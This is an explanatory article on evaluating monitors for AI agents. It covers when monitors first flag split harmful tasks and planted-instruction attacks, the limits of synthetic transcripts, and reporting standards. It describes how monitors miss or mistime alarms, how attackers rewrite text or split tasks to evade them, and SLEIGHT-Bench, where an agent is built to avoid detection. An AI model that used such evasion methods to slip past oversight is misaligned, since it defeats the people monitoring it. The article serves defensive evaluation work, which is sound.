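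Suppose a company forbids building robots, and an employee uses an agent to build one anyway. In its first 11 messages, the agent compares batteries and motors, which any employee may ask it to do. It decides to order a robot chassis in message 12 and sends a finished assembly plan to a workshop in message 21. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls in the window from message 12 to message 21. A monitor that flags message 4 gets no credit, even if it also flags message 12, and a monitor that first flags message 22 gets none either.

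Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were prompted language models and three used guard models. The table gives the results for four of them, with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. Both recall columns refer to split tasks and cap false positives at 10%:

| What the monitor judges | AUC, split tasks | AUC, planted instructions | Recall | Timed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
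| Latest action, without earlier messages | 0.90 | 0.92 | 78% | 33% |
| Latest action, with the full record | 0.95 | 0.99 | 94% | 43% |
| The agent's conduct, from quotes that a first model call picks out | 0.95 | 0.99 | 93% | 50% |
| Purpose of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 96% | 17% |

The monitors that judged the agent's conduct separated harmful runs from harmless ones well for both split tasks and planted instructions, but they timed the alarm correctly in at most half of the split tasks. Timing was much better for planted instructions, where the monitor with the full record had a timed recall of 95%. The agent usually acts on a planted instruction at once, so there is little harmless preparation to flag by mistake.

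These timed-recall figures are also somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing which one gave the best timing on the test runs. A provider has to set it in advance. The next table shows when the first flag came on split tasks after the researchers had set the thresholds on separate harmless runs:

| What the monitor judges | Early | In the window | Late | Never |
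|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest action, without earlier messages | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Latest action, with the full record | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| The agent's conduct, from quotes | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Purpose of the whole conversation | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |

The monitor with the full record now does worse than the one that reads only the latest message. This ranking held on average when the researchers repeated the procedure with 500 random divisions of the harmless runs. All the monitors rarely flag late, so the problem is almost entirely that they flag too early.

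An early flag isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation for the harmful act, which their definition deliberately leaves outside the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one had nothing harmful before it. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the best monitor's timed recall from 50% to 63%. The monitor of overall purpose often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it, and counting only its flags on the agent's messages raised its timed recall from 17% to 41%. The low figures therefore partly reflect how the test defines a timely flag. But if a service blocks whatever it flags, early flags would also block the many people who compare batteries and motors and never build a robot.

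Felicia and colleagues measured how promptly systems flagged coding agents that departed from their assigned tasks, counting a first flag as timely if it came within three steps after the violation began. A system with 847 pattern-matching rules had a recall of 86%, but only 23% of its detections were timely, about what random timing would produce. More than three-quarters of its alerts came on harmless code before the violation. The 23% figure excludes harmful runs that the system missed. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all harmful runs flagged in time, about 20%, which is the fairer figure to compare with timed recall.

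### Transcripts written by one model

The Oxford benchmark contains no recordings of real attacks. Pramod and colleagues took the sub-requests and the beginnings of the runs with planted instructions from existing collections. Gemma 4 wrote nearly everything else, including the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, so no tool actually ran. The simulated website tends to give the agent whatever it needs for the next step, while a real one might reject a login or return a confusing error. The 25 simulated tools include one for creating a virus, which few commercial agents would offer, and a run that used it would be easy to flag.

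Gemma was also told the harmful goal, so the runs it wrote could contain clues that a real agent would not leave. To check, the researchers regenerated 50 runs without telling it the goal. A monitor flagged 42 of the original runs and 40 of the new ones, which suggests that telling Gemma the goal does not explain the results. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated tool results may contain other clues they did not test for.

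Using other models as monitors gave similar results. On split tasks without extra requests mixed in, ten models that judged the latest action using the full record had a timed recall of 43% to 56%. But all ten read transcripts by the same author, so this does not rule out a weakness in the transcripts.

The window's starting points are uncertain too, because Claude Opus 5 chose them for the split tasks. On a sample of 40 runs, a model from another company chose exactly the same message in 27. In most of the other 13, the two models disagreed about whether an action was harmful at all. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 runs labelled harmful, and the researchers left these out of the recall and timing figures.

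Synthetic runs are practical because companies rarely release transcripts of real attacks. They are also quick to produce, with the whole benchmark taking an estimated 8 to 11 hours to generate on one graphics processor. The benchmark is useful for comparing monitors under the same conditions, but recall may be different on live traffic.

### What the attacker may change

Pramod and colleagues also let an attacker model rewrite the text around the agent's actions in 40 split tasks that a monitor had caught. The attacker had up to five attempts per task and learned why each one had failed. It succeeded once against the monitor that judged the latest action with the full record. Because it could change only the wording, not the actions, this result is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. Pramod and colleagues contrast their test with SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the agent itself is the adversary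 and its actions are designed to avoid detection. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of that benchmark's 40 attacks in all ten trials. Neither test lets the attacker send different requests to get different actions, as someone splitting a task on a live service can.

A small change to an attack can greatly change a detector's result if the detector relies on something the attacker controls. When Abbasi and colleagues lengthened the planted text in AgentDrift sessions, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%, because it had learned that attacked sessions in this collection tended to contain shorter tool results. In AgentDojo, the same change slightly raised recall. The researchers did not check whether the longer instructions would still have fooled an agent, so the drop points to a weakness in the detector but does not measure how often the attacks would succeed. Only one of the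 eleven evaluations they examined included attackers who adapt. Sun and colleagues found that even one retry can matter a great deal against the defences that performed best on a single attempt.

### Whether the task needed a strong model

A defence can also look better than it is when attackers could have completed many of the tasks it stops without using the protected service. Suppose a monitor catches 45 of 50 split tasks, but attackers could have completed 40 of the 50 with an open model on their own computers. If the five missed tasks are all among the other ten, the monitor has 90% recall but stops only half of the tasks that required the service.

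Misuse uplift corrects for this, but suitable tasks are hard to find. Brown and colleagues report that no question they tried, from either difficult mathematics questions or standard jailbreak requests, was both hard enough for weak models and refused by guarded ones. Pramod and colleagues did not measure uplift. An attacker could run Gemma 4, the open model that generated their agent's turns, without any monitor. However, its success with simulated tools does not show that it could complete the tasks with real ones.

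### What a report on a defence should state

A comparison of monitors can easily leave out how much computation each one uses. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each of 30 equally long messages processes the equivalent of 465 messages. Longer reasoning adds computation and may not improve detection. When Pramod and colleagues had monitors reason step by step, Gemma wrote 49 to 80 times as much text for a gain of 0.01 to 0.04 in AUC. Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as much, and its AUC fell slightly.

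Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating the attack rate and the mix of harmless cases behind every precision figure. Sun and colleagues want reports on stateful monitors to explain which requests the monitor groups together, why that grouping should match the people who combine the answers, and what happens after a block. The table builds on both sets of advice, with example entries for an invented monitor that has 90% recall:

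| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of history | Which requests the monitor judges together, and what links them | All conversations from one login over 30 days |
| Benign comparison | Which harmless cases the test included, with a separate false-positive rate for each group | 3% of ordinary users' battery, torque and sensor questions; 0.1% of other questions |
| False-positive budget | The permitted rate, what it counts, how the researchers set the threshold, and the precision at a stated attack rate | 1% of accounts; threshold set on the previous month's traffic; 0.9% of flags correct with one attacker in 10,000 accounts |
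| Retries | How many attempts the attacker had, what could change between them, and what the monitor does after a block | Five attempts, each with new wording and a new account; the monitor keeps blocked requests on record |
| Delay | How long users wait, and how many attacks the monitor first flags early, in time, late or never | 0.2 seconds; 30% early, 55% in time, 5% late, 10% never |
| Computing cost | The extra model calls and the extra text the monitor reads and writes | One extra call per request; 4,000 tokens read and 100 written |
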